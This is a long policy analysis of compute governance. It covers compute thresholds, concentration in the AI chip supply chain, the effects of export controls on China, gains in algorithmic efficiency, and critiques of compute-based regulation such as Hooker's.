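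A fixed threshold can also catch too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI similarly concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to handle many models or keep raising the threshold. Both forecasts depend on outside estimates of training compute, so they may be too high if other companies' models resemble Anthropic's.

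Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They expected it to catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year. This would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but developers could no longer tell from their own records whether the law applied to them. They would also need to know the size of the largest run, which probably belongs to a competitor and may well be secret. A regulator could collect the totals in confidence and announce the threshold each year.

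Regulators now want to limit some things that can't be counted. In November 2026, California published recommendations that would give the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). Counting the operations in a training run wouldn't reveal this, because the number is the same whether people or a model designed the run.

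## Supply-chain concentration and changing hardware markets

Detectability, excludability and quantifiability are mostly properties of chips and the buildings that hold them, while supply-chain concentration is a property of the chip market, which can change even if the chips don't. If twenty companies made H100s instead of one, a cluster of H100s would draw just as much power, and an inspector could count the chips just as easily. But an authority tracking buyers would need records from all twenty companies, and a buyer refused by nineteen of them could go to the twentieth.

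A ban on selling to a certain buyer quickly becomes harder to enforce as the number of suppliers grows. Suppose each supplier has a 95% chance of obeying the ban, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them obey is 86% (0.95^3) with three suppliers, but 36% (0.95^20) with twenty.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on supply-chain concentration but warn that the supply chain could change. That rating still seems right for the machines and factories that produce advanced chips. It is more doubtful for chip design, where Nvidia has more competition than it did, and most doubtful in China, where Huawei now sells nearly as many AI chips as Nvidia does.

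### Market share and chokepoints

A chokepoint is a production step that few suppliers control and that nobody can bypass or replace quickly. ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines are the standard example, because they took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. A large market share alone gives a regulator little leverage. If one company sells 90% of a product but its rivals could replace that output within months, a ban on its sales delays the buyer by a few months.

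A company's market share can also fall without weakening a chokepoint if its new competitors depend on the same supplier further up the chain, so it helps to look at each stage separately.

| Stage | Position in Sastry and colleagues | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, 100% | Chinese alternative unlikely before 2030 |
| Advanced contract fabrication | TSMC about 90%, Samsung about 10% (2020) | TSMC makes the AI chips of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon |
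| High-bandwidth memory | Not among the concentrated steps in their summary | Nvidia uses about 52% of world output (2026) |
| Chip design | Nvidia, over 90% of data-centre GPUs | Nvidia, 65.5% of AI compute shipped (late 2025) |
| Cloud computing | A few large providers | Five companies own 71% of AI compute (late 2025) |

ASML's lithography monopoly does not give it complete control over advanced chips. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older deep ultraviolet machines and exposes the same layer several times to get finer patterns, which is slower and more expensive. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain limited to roughly 5-nanometre technology until at least the end of the decade.

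ASML's leverage also lasts longer than a chip seller's because its machines need servicing. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, pointed out in 2023 that ASML needed the Dutch government's approval to repair certain machines in China.

Even Huawei, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, has relied on TSMC to fabricate processors. Epoch AI cites a teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, that found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled such parts.

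High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron, make nearly all of it outside China. Sastry and colleagues' summary lists design, lithography and fabrication as examples of concentrated steps and does not mention memory. But HBM is now the main limit on Huawei's production, so a list of chokepoints evidently needs regular revision.

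Ownership of chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% by the end of 2025. These figures differ from the companies' share of the cloud market because they use many of the chips themselves. Ownership is probably the more useful figure for a regulator who wants to know where the compute is.

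### Putting a number on concentration

Economists often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). They square each company's percentage share and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, on the index, and a market of 100 equal companies scores 100. If two companies split a market 90/10, as TSMC and Samsung did in 2020, the index is 8,100 + 100 = 8,200. If three companies have 60%, 25% and 15%, it is 3,600 + 625 + 225 = 4,450. Squaring the shares gives the largest companies most of the weight. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and both examples are far above that threshold.

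Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, lists the compute that the main chip designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. It converts each chip's 8-bit speed into an equivalent number of H100s.

| Designer | H100 equivalents shipped | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% | 4,290 |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% | 467 |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% | 25 |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% | 24 |
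| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% | 9 |

The squares add up to an index of about 4,800. Nvidia's 65.5% is a share of a market that includes Google's and Amazon's own chips, whereas the "over 90%" in the 2024 paper covered only data-centre GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia and AMD sell, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Between Nvidia and AMD alone, Nvidia still shipped 93% of the compute. The GPU market has hardly become more competitive, and Nvidia's competition comes mainly from other kinds of chip.

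The index also depends on the stage of the supply chain. Since TSMC makes the chips of the first four designers in the table, its share of the same shipments is at least 97%, which gives an index of about 9,400. Competition between Nvidia and other designers would therefore matter little to a regulator who could work through TSMC.

One thing the index leaves out is where the suppliers are, which Wassenaar's officials consider under "foreign availability".

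### Chips designed by cloud companies

Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are the largest alternative to Nvidia's chips. According to Epoch AI's notes on chip sales, Google designs the general architecture, and the American company Broadcom does the detailed design and orders the chips from TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that, thanks to TPUs, Google owned more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025.

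Production has since grown fast. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65% more than in the second. Because the newer TPUs are more powerful, the compute shipped doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

Google may not be catching up, because Nvidia seems to have grown almost as fast. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, or an average of 5.75 million a quarter. Google's third-quarter total is about 35% of that average, compared with 33% of Nvidia's shipments in late 2025. The comparison is rough because it sets a single quarter against an average. Nvidia also faces more competition for outside customers. According to The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers*, AMD and other smaller rivals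 were winning customers from Nvidia even before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026.

The fact that Google keeps many of its chips matters more to a regulator than the fact that it is a second large designer. A rule on sales covers the chips Nvidia delivers to customers, but not the TPUs Google puts in its own data centres, because no outside customer buys them. To cover those, the regulator would have to act on Google itself or on the orders placed with TSMC.

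### Huawei and the Chinese supply chain

Nvidia had 34% of China's market for data-centre AI chips in the first half of 2026 and Huawei had 28%, according to figures from the market researcher IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Those two shares contribute 1,940 to the index. If no other company outsold Huawei, the total can't be much above 2,800, so the Chinese market is far less concentrated than the world market. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) names Cambricon, Hygon and Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head as the other Chinese designers with a growing role.

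Huawei still makes only a small share of the world's AI compute. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that it will produce about 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. According to Epoch AI's longer report, Huawei should make about 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million much faster ones. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, which first shipped in 2022.

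About a third of those 1.5 million chips depend on foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that 430,000 use HBM from stockpiles or earlier smuggling and another 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. It expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only 240,000 chips use Chinese HBM, and the remaining 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that Chinese companies can already make in quantity.

Chinese memory production is growing quickly from a low base. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and analysts expect 100,000 by the end of 2028. Even so, Epoch AI calculates that without foreign HBM, Huawei would produce only about 1% as much compute as Nvidia in 2028. On very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, while Nvidia should make the equivalent of nearly 100 million in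 2028.

The bottleneck changes during this period. In 2026, Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese manufacturers can supply to Huawei. By 2028 that ratio should fall to 11 times, while Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory should rise from about 3 times to 9 times. Restrictions on memory would then matter less, and restrictions on lithography, which keep Huawei's processors slow, would matter more. These figures all come from a single model by Epoch AI, though Epoch says the gap remains very large even at the edges of its uncertainty ranges.

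Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's Horinger data centre runs about 113,000 Ascend chips. These are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. The 90% interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. However, the comparison covers only single sites, and China could have more compute than its largest one suggests if it has many medium-sized data centres.

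Huawei's chips do better at serving users than at training models. Serving often depends on how fast a chip can read its memory, and the best version of the Ascend 950 may match Nvidia's B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar, if Epoch AI's prices are right. In December 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek announced that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. DeepSeek had tried to train an earlier model on Ascend chips, but it couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei engineers, so it went back to Nvidia.

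Software is part of the problem with Chinese chips. Epoch AI describes their programming tools as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Developers can still train on Chinese chips at a higher cost. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. If Meituan's claim is true, frontier-scale training is already possible without Nvidia.

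### Does using a chokepoint destroy it?

The most common objection to chip controls is that they help the targeted country develop substitutes. While Chinese companies could buy any Nvidia chip they liked, they had little reason to put up with Huawei's software. A ban gives Huawei customers it could not otherwise have won. Their purchases fund its next chips, and their engineers find the bugs. Eventually the substitute is good enough that buyers stay with it even if the ban ends, and the country that imposed the ban has lost its leverage and its sales. Jensen Huang was the best-known advocate of this view, according to *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China. He had an obvious commercial interest in the argument, but it could still be right.

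Chinese chip designers now supply more than half of their home market, and DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia's sales of the H20, its chip for China, fell by $4 billion in one quarter of 2025. A Huawei executive said that year that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, though Huawei has as much reason to exaggerate as Nvidia does. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, cites a *New York Times* report that Chinese AI now relies heavily on Huawei, despite Trump's attempt to cripple the company during his first term.

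It is much less clear how much of this the controls caused. According to Rhodium Group, the Chinese government is trying to do without American chips to promote self-reliance, and it would probably have supported Huawei even without the controls. Substitution has also stayed mostly within China so far. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has postponed selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home. This supports both sides, since the controls have given Huawei more customers than it can supply, but Huawei isn't yet taking the world market from Nvidia.

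Supporters of the controls reply that the aim is delay, and that a substitute arriving in 2032 would not undo the controls' effects before then. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* adds that the controls are about advanced AI rather than semiconductors as such. On this view, the controls have not failed if China's chip industry grows, as long as Chinese AI developers have less compute than they would have had without them.

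The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. This roughly fits Epoch AI's estimates, which are in H100 equivalents, since an H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100. The Council also claims that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output even if it made a hundred times as many chips by 2027. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates, because a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100 equivalents, close to what Nvidia should be making in 2028.

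Rhodium Group has modelled the choice more fully, comparing all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. In one scenario, the US government lets Chinese companies rent compute from large US cloud providers. In the other, it enforces tight controls on chips, smuggling and renting. The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms in 2030 under each scenario.

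| | China expands chip production slowly | China expands chip production quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighter controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Tighter controls lead to a larger gap in both columns, but comparing figures within a column assumes that the controls do not affect how fast China expands. Critics argue that tighter controls speed up that expansion. If they are right, the fair comparison is between looser controls with slow expansion and tighter controls with fast expansion. The gap in 2030 is 5 times in both cases, so even on the critics' assumption, tighter controls do not reduce the United States' lead in that year. They also produce a larger gap before then, 12 times in 2027 compared with 7 under looser controls.

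After 2030 the comparison could favour the critics, because China would then have a strong chip industry that no foreign government could shut down. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Rhodium Group says it depends on whether AI systems that design their own successors will give the leading country a decisive advantage or have more gradual effects. Using up a chokepoint now makes sense if the next few years are decisive, but otherwise the United States may no longer have that leverage when it wants it.

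The objection also applies more strongly to chips than to lithography machines. Developers improve a mediocre chip's software by using it, and they can make up for the chip's slowness by connecting more of them, as Huawei does. A manufacturer without EUV machines can't compensate so easily. Someone who accepts Huang's argument about chips could consistently favour strict controls on the equipment for making them.

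### Consumer hardware

A buyer who can't get AI chips might turn to gaming cards, ordinary processors or Apple computers. Researchers already use such machines widely. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026*, an investor's count of the hardware that AI papers mention, found 998 citations of Apple's chips in 2026, compared with 472 for AMD's and 213 for Huawei's Ascend 910. Citations don't measure computing power, and many of these researchers were probably running small models on their own computers.

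The AI Now Institute cites estimates that the best AI chips are 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as the best general-purpose processors. At those ratios, a large training run that costs $1 million on AI chips would cost $10 million to $1 billion on general-purpose processors. Better software could narrow the difference. In 2019, researchers at Rice University trained one network 3.5 times faster on an ordinary server processor than on an Nvidia AI chip by computing only the parts of the network likely to respond to each example. Developers have not widely adopted the method, and it may not suit other kinds of network.

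TSMC also makes many consumer chips, but this concentration is of little use to a regulator. TSMC could stop making laptop processors, but no government would ask it to. Restricting these products would burden millions of people who have nothing to do with frontier AI, and manufacturers couldn't tell the few relevant buyers from everyone else. Consumer hardware is poorly suited to training a frontier model, though it works well for running a small, already trained one.

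### A criterion that rewards monopoly

A market with one supplier meets the supply-chain concentration criterion better than a market with ten. This should trouble anyone who worries about the power of large technology companies. An authority that relies on Nvidia's dominance to enforce its rules has a reason to protect that dominance, and Nvidia has a reason to emphasize its own usefulness to the authority.

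The AI Now Institute calls compute "profoundly monopolized" at key points. It says dominant firms can charge high prices, and a failure at one of them can affect everybody who depends on it. Start-ups that want to build large models need credits or contracts from big cloud companies, which may be their competitors. Public programmes can also reinforce this concentration. According to the institute, the original proposal for an American research resource would have amounted to licensing contracts with one or more of the same cloud companies.

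Regulation could add to this power. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, once proposed that AI chips be sold only to companies that could demonstrate safe and ethical use. Whoever judged that would decide which companies could compete in AI. A government in that role could favour its allies, and a chipmaker could favour its best customers.

Large suppliers may also influence the officials who are supposed to regulate through them. Rhodium Group cites reports that the US Commerce Department paused an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singaporean company suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the export-control agency. If those reports are accurate, having only one company to deal with made the agency's work harder.

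Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power among the risks of compute governance. They recommend that governments leave small users alone, protect privacy, reserve controls for very large risks, regularly review which technologies they control, and attach substantive and procedural safeguards to every control. After a review, a government might, for example, stop controlling a chip that was exceptional in 2022 but has since become ordinary. These limits on officials are sensible, but they do nothing about Nvidia's prices or cloud companies' power over start-ups.

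The AI Now Institute points to nondiscrimination rules, which governments have used against monopolies over other critical infrastructure. A rule for chips might require Nvidia to sell on equal terms to every customer the law does not exclude. Nvidia would lose much of its discretion over who gets scarce chips, while the government could still bar particular buyers. The rule would not reduce the government's own power, so it would need procedural safeguards as well.

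Competition policy aims to reduce the concentration that this criterion favors, but the conflict is perhaps smaller than it seems. Suppose that a court split Nvidia into two equal companies. With the 2025 figures, the index for chip design would fall from about 4,800 to 2,700, a very large change for a competition authority. But an export-control agency would only have six designers to watch instead of five, and all the large ones would still depend on TSMC. The agency's concern is whether a new supplier would cooperate with it. A second maker of EUV machines would end the chokepoint if it were in China, but one in Japan would benefit chip manufacturers without making the agency's job much harder.

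## Does the input matter enough to be worth regulating?

An input can meet all four criteria and still have little to do with the harm a government wants to prevent. The full argument for regulating compute also needs two claims that have nothing to do with how easy chips are to regulate:

1. Developers need large amounts of compute to make frontier models.
2. The gravest risks from AI come from frontier models.
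3. Compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and it comes from a concentrated supply chain.
4. So compute is a good regulatory target.

The four criteria support only the third line. If someone could train a frontier model on a laptop, or if small models caused the worst disasters, a regulator could still find and count the H100s in a data centre just as easily, but would gain little from doing so.

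A critic might say that regulators like compute because they can measure it, and neglect things that matter more but are harder to measure. The same thing can happen in road safety. Police can measure a driver's speed accurately, but they have no comparable instrument for tiredness. Speed cameras are still worth having because speeding kills people. But a police force that relied only on cameras would do nothing about tired drivers, and its records would not show the problem.

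Heim and Koessler, who support compute thresholds, preferred training compute to other metrics even though they rated its correlation with risk only "medium". Whether that is a sensible compromise depends on how closely compute tracks capability and how closely capability tracks harm.

### How quickly the requirement falls

The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years, which is below even the EU's threshold of 10^25.

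Nobody knows the rate precisely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from a research institute that wants an international halt to work on superintelligence, cites an older estimate of threefold a year. That estimate used models from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pretraining. The post fits a trend to the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025, includes later stages of training, and estimates 16- to 60-fold a year. The table shows what each rate would mean for a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today.

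| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The highest estimates probably overstate progress at the frontier. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post pointed out that some of the models in the comparison, such as xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama, were widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later developers can easily match such models with much less compute. The commenter would estimate separate rates for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

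Even at the sixfold rate, better algorithms reduce the importance of compute and also make the compute that is still needed harder to detect. 10,000 H100s running at 30% of their 8-bit peak speed need 195 days to perform 10^26 operations, and a site of that size is around the smallest that outsiders can reliably find. After two years of sixfold annual gains, 280 H100s drawing less than 0.4 MW could train an equally capable model in the same time.

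Kaplan gives the strongest recent evidence that this is happening at the frontier. He disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and wrote that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, added that compute reflects the pace of frontier progress less accurately than people had expected, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. He said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had escaped regulation because the rules relied on the 10^26 threshold.

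Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish thinks this would affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. This belief is flattering to Anthropic, but it is also an argument for regulating more of the company's own models.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a threshold of 10^25 operations would burden smaller developers and help richer ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put the threshold about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations used for leading models. Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakened that comparison, since most of its 2026 models used less than ten times the proposed threshold. But his concern about small developers has some merit, because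 10^25 operations cost about $7 million at Heim and Koessler's optimistic prices, which many start-ups can afford.

### Why the largest buyers can stay ahead

Compute can still matter as algorithms improve. Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that better algorithms let more people afford a given level of performance and let everyone get better performance from the compute they already have. A company with 100 times as much compute as its competitor benefits too, so it can remain the first to reach new capabilities.

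Suppose the leader trains with 10^27 operations and a smaller company with 10^25, and that both use the same algorithms and never increase their budgets. The leader will always have 100 times as much compute. But the smaller company will eventually match the leader's original model, after a delay given by

delay in years = log(ratio of compute) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

With sixfold gains, the delay is log(100) ÷ log(6), or about 2.6 years. With threefold gains it is 4.2 years, and with 60-fold gains it is 1.1 years. So faster algorithmic progress shortens the leader's head start even though its compute advantage stays the same. This is a problem for anyone who sees compute controls mainly as a way to gain time, as Sastry and colleagues do.

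The calculation may understate the leader's advantage, because some algorithms help more when a developer has more compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but 4 times as efficient at 10^25. The larger developer would start with 100,000 times as much compute as the smaller one and end up with the equivalent of about 360,000 times as much. A small laboratory would gain almost nothing from the technique, even if it read about it on the day of publication. The leader can also keep its methods secret.

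Forum users drew opposite conclusions from Anthropic's disclosure. backslashN thought it was very bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. He guessed that the strongest Claude model had taken about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that new methods might reduce this to 10^26. He expected the largest training run of the following year to take around 1.5 × 10^27. His guesses fit the pattern that Pilz, Heim and Brown describe, in which developers use efficiency gains to make better models as well as cheaper ones.

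The disagreement is partly about what "large amounts of compute" refers to. A developer may need fairly little compute for the training run that produces a model, but far more for the experiments it ran to learn how to train the model with so little. The main training run of DeepSeek's V3 cost about $5.4 million at the company's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, excluding earlier research and experiments.

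The AI evaluator METR estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more chips for testing their ideas. After accounting for this, he puts AI's share below 50%.

Tadepalli uses a model in which

progress in software is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

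If AI makes the research staff ten times as productive and the company also gets ten times as much research compute, progress is ten times as fast. If a regulator holds research compute constant, progress is only about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55). The exponents come from another forum writer's model and are very uncertain, although Tadepalli says his main conclusion doesn't depend on them.

It is doubtful that every frontier model needs an enormous training run, but a company probably still needs enormous amounts of compute to stay at the frontier. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This strengthens the case for chip controls, which limit experiments as well as training. It gives much less support to a threshold based on the size of a single training run.

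### Capability without more pretraining

Even if algorithms stopped improving, a model's training compute would not determine what people could do with it. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that frontier regulation relied on a period when developers improved their models mainly through larger pretraining runs. Regulators could watch a few rich companies buy scarce chips and roughly predict the results. Caputo thinks this period is ending because developers are running short of good text, and expects more companies to compete using a wider variety of methods, making it harder for regulators to know what to monitor.

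Pretraining has kept improving despite the shortage. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to METR's analysis in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). But measured capabilities have not sped up as much, and researchers disagree about why.

Caputo's warning about other sources of capability has held up better. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored lower on the same index, 137 to 149. The comparisons are imperfect because the companies measure loss on different text and the capability tests used different settings, but they still support Kaplan's objection to limits based on loss.

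Reinforcement learning takes compute, so a rule that counts all training operations can include it. Inference is harder to include, because most of it happens after the developer has counted them. A user can have a model reason for longer, or have it write many answers and keep the best.

If a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, at about two operations per parameter, a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10^14 operations. Writing 1,000 such answers and choosing the best takes 2 × 10^17 operations, or about 11 minutes on one H100. Choosing among many answers works well when a computer can check them, for instance by running code.

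*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass may need only 10^24 when the model makes heavy use of inference. The developer would save 9.9 × 10^25 training operations, enough compute for about 500 million questions if 1,000 attempts per question closed the gap. A popular chatbot might receive that many questions quickly, so its owner would have good reason to train a larger model instead. But someone who wants answers to a few hundred very hard questions would use only a tiny fraction of the savings. A training threshold is therefore least reliable for a small group with a specific aim, and such a group could well be dangerous.

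Ansari also points to scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools, store information and work through a long task. Scaffolding can turn a modest model into a powerful agent without further training. Ansari concludes that the claim "training compute determines capability" is false at the frontier. That seems right if "determines" means that nothing else matters. But regulators can still learn something from training compute, and Ansari still thinks it is useful for an initial screening.

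Distillation weakens the link further. A developer has a strong model write examples, then trains a smaller model on them. In January 2025, DeepSeek released small models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its much larger R1 model. If each example contains 5,000 tokens, the total is 4 billion tokens. Fine-tuning a model with 32 billion parameters on them takes 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9), or about 7.7 × 10^20 operations. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold, not counting the compute used to pretrain that model.

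The EU counts the operations used to generate synthetic data, but doing so adds very little to the student model's total. A teacher model that uses 100 billion parameters per token could generate all 4 billion tokens with about 8 × 10^20 operations. Unless the total also includes the teacher's training, it will omit the computation that made the student good.

Inference and distillation still depend on chips. Running a model takes hardware, and distilling a student model requires a teacher model that someone has already trained with more compute. Limits on compute can therefore delay distillation by delaying the teacher. Once the teacher is available, though, they do little to stop people from distilling a student that runs on consumer hardware.

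### Dangerous models below the frontier

Frontier models plausibly pose the gravest risks, because new capabilities usually appear in them first. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that society is least prepared for these capabilities, and that watching the frontier lets governments see in advance what many more people will soon be able to do.

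However, a disaster may come from a later model rather than the first one with a dangerous capability. Suppose a leading company trains a model that could help someone create a dangerous virus, and blocks the relevant requests. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, another group could reach the same capability two years later with a thirty-sixth of the compute and publish the weights without safeguards. The later model would be far from the frontier but much more dangerous to the public. Pilz, Heim and Brown accept this implication, and want large developers to warn governments early so that society can prepare defences before the capability spreads.

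Specialised biological models can be dangerous without being near the frontier of general-purpose AI. In 2025 the Arc Institute, an American research organisation, released Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. If each letter counts as a token, the usual formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12), or about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. This was a very large training run for biology but less than a quarter of the EU threshold. To reduce the risk of misuse, the developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, a precaution unrelated to the amount of compute.

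An example from chemistry needed even less compute. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, Urbina and colleagues (2022) took software that normally steers its designs away from toxic molecules and changed it to favor them. In less than six hours on the company's server, it generated 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including the nerve agent VX. They did not make any of the molecules, and such a list would still have to be turned into a weapon, but no compute threshold high enough to exempt ordinary research would have covered this software.

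One could still defend the focus on frontier models on the grounds that they could help more people use biological design tools. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes between these tools, which could increase the harm that experts can do, and language models, which could help many more people do harm by explaining the steps. On this view, an expert may need only a design tool that took little compute, while a novice also needs a capable general-purpose model to explain how to use it. Frontier agents that can operate scientific software on their own make this combination more worrying.

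This defence covers only part of the risk. A state laboratory or a rogue specialist may not need a chatbot's help. A much lower threshold for biological models, like the one in the 2023 US executive order, could cover many university laboratories. Governments probably need other controls for these tools, such as screening by the companies that make DNA to order.

### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker's 2024 essay *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* is the best-known criticism of compute thresholds. Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, called the thresholds in force shortsighted and likely to fail. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes rapidly, and that people who rely on thresholds overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will emerge at which scale.

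Part of her evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B, which had come out about seven months earlier and had more than 20 times as many parameters. The difference in training compute was smaller, because Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. The usual formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 operations for Llama 3 8B and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, a ratio of about five to one. A regulator with a fixed compute threshold between the two would still have regulated only the weaker model.

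But the example compares an old model with a newer one. Pilz, Heim and Brown would also expect that result, and would add that the newer methods improve the next large model too. Hooker has a strong argument against keeping a threshold fixed for years, but a weaker one against using compute to compare models trained at about the same time.

Her point about predicting abilities is harder to answer. Scaling laws forecast loss, which is an average over a lot of text. Caputo notes that models sometimes show abilities nobody predicted. A regulator who knows that a new model will have 5% lower loss does not know whether it can write a working cyberattack. Models do not become dangerous at any particular number of operations, so any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary.

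Hooker recommended thresholds that change over time, combined with other measures of risk. This is close to the proposal of Heim and Koessler, who would use compute only to decide which models to examine. They disagree mainly about mistakes in that selection. Heim and Koessler can tolerate a filter that selects many harmless models, because evaluation will clear them. But nobody evaluates a dangerous model that the filter misses, so Hooker's criticism matters most for models below the threshold, which now include some frontier models.

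Her essay is about thresholds, so it does not directly challenge controls on chips. An export-control official can accept all her claims about individual models and still think that a country with a tenth of the chips will produce less advanced AI.

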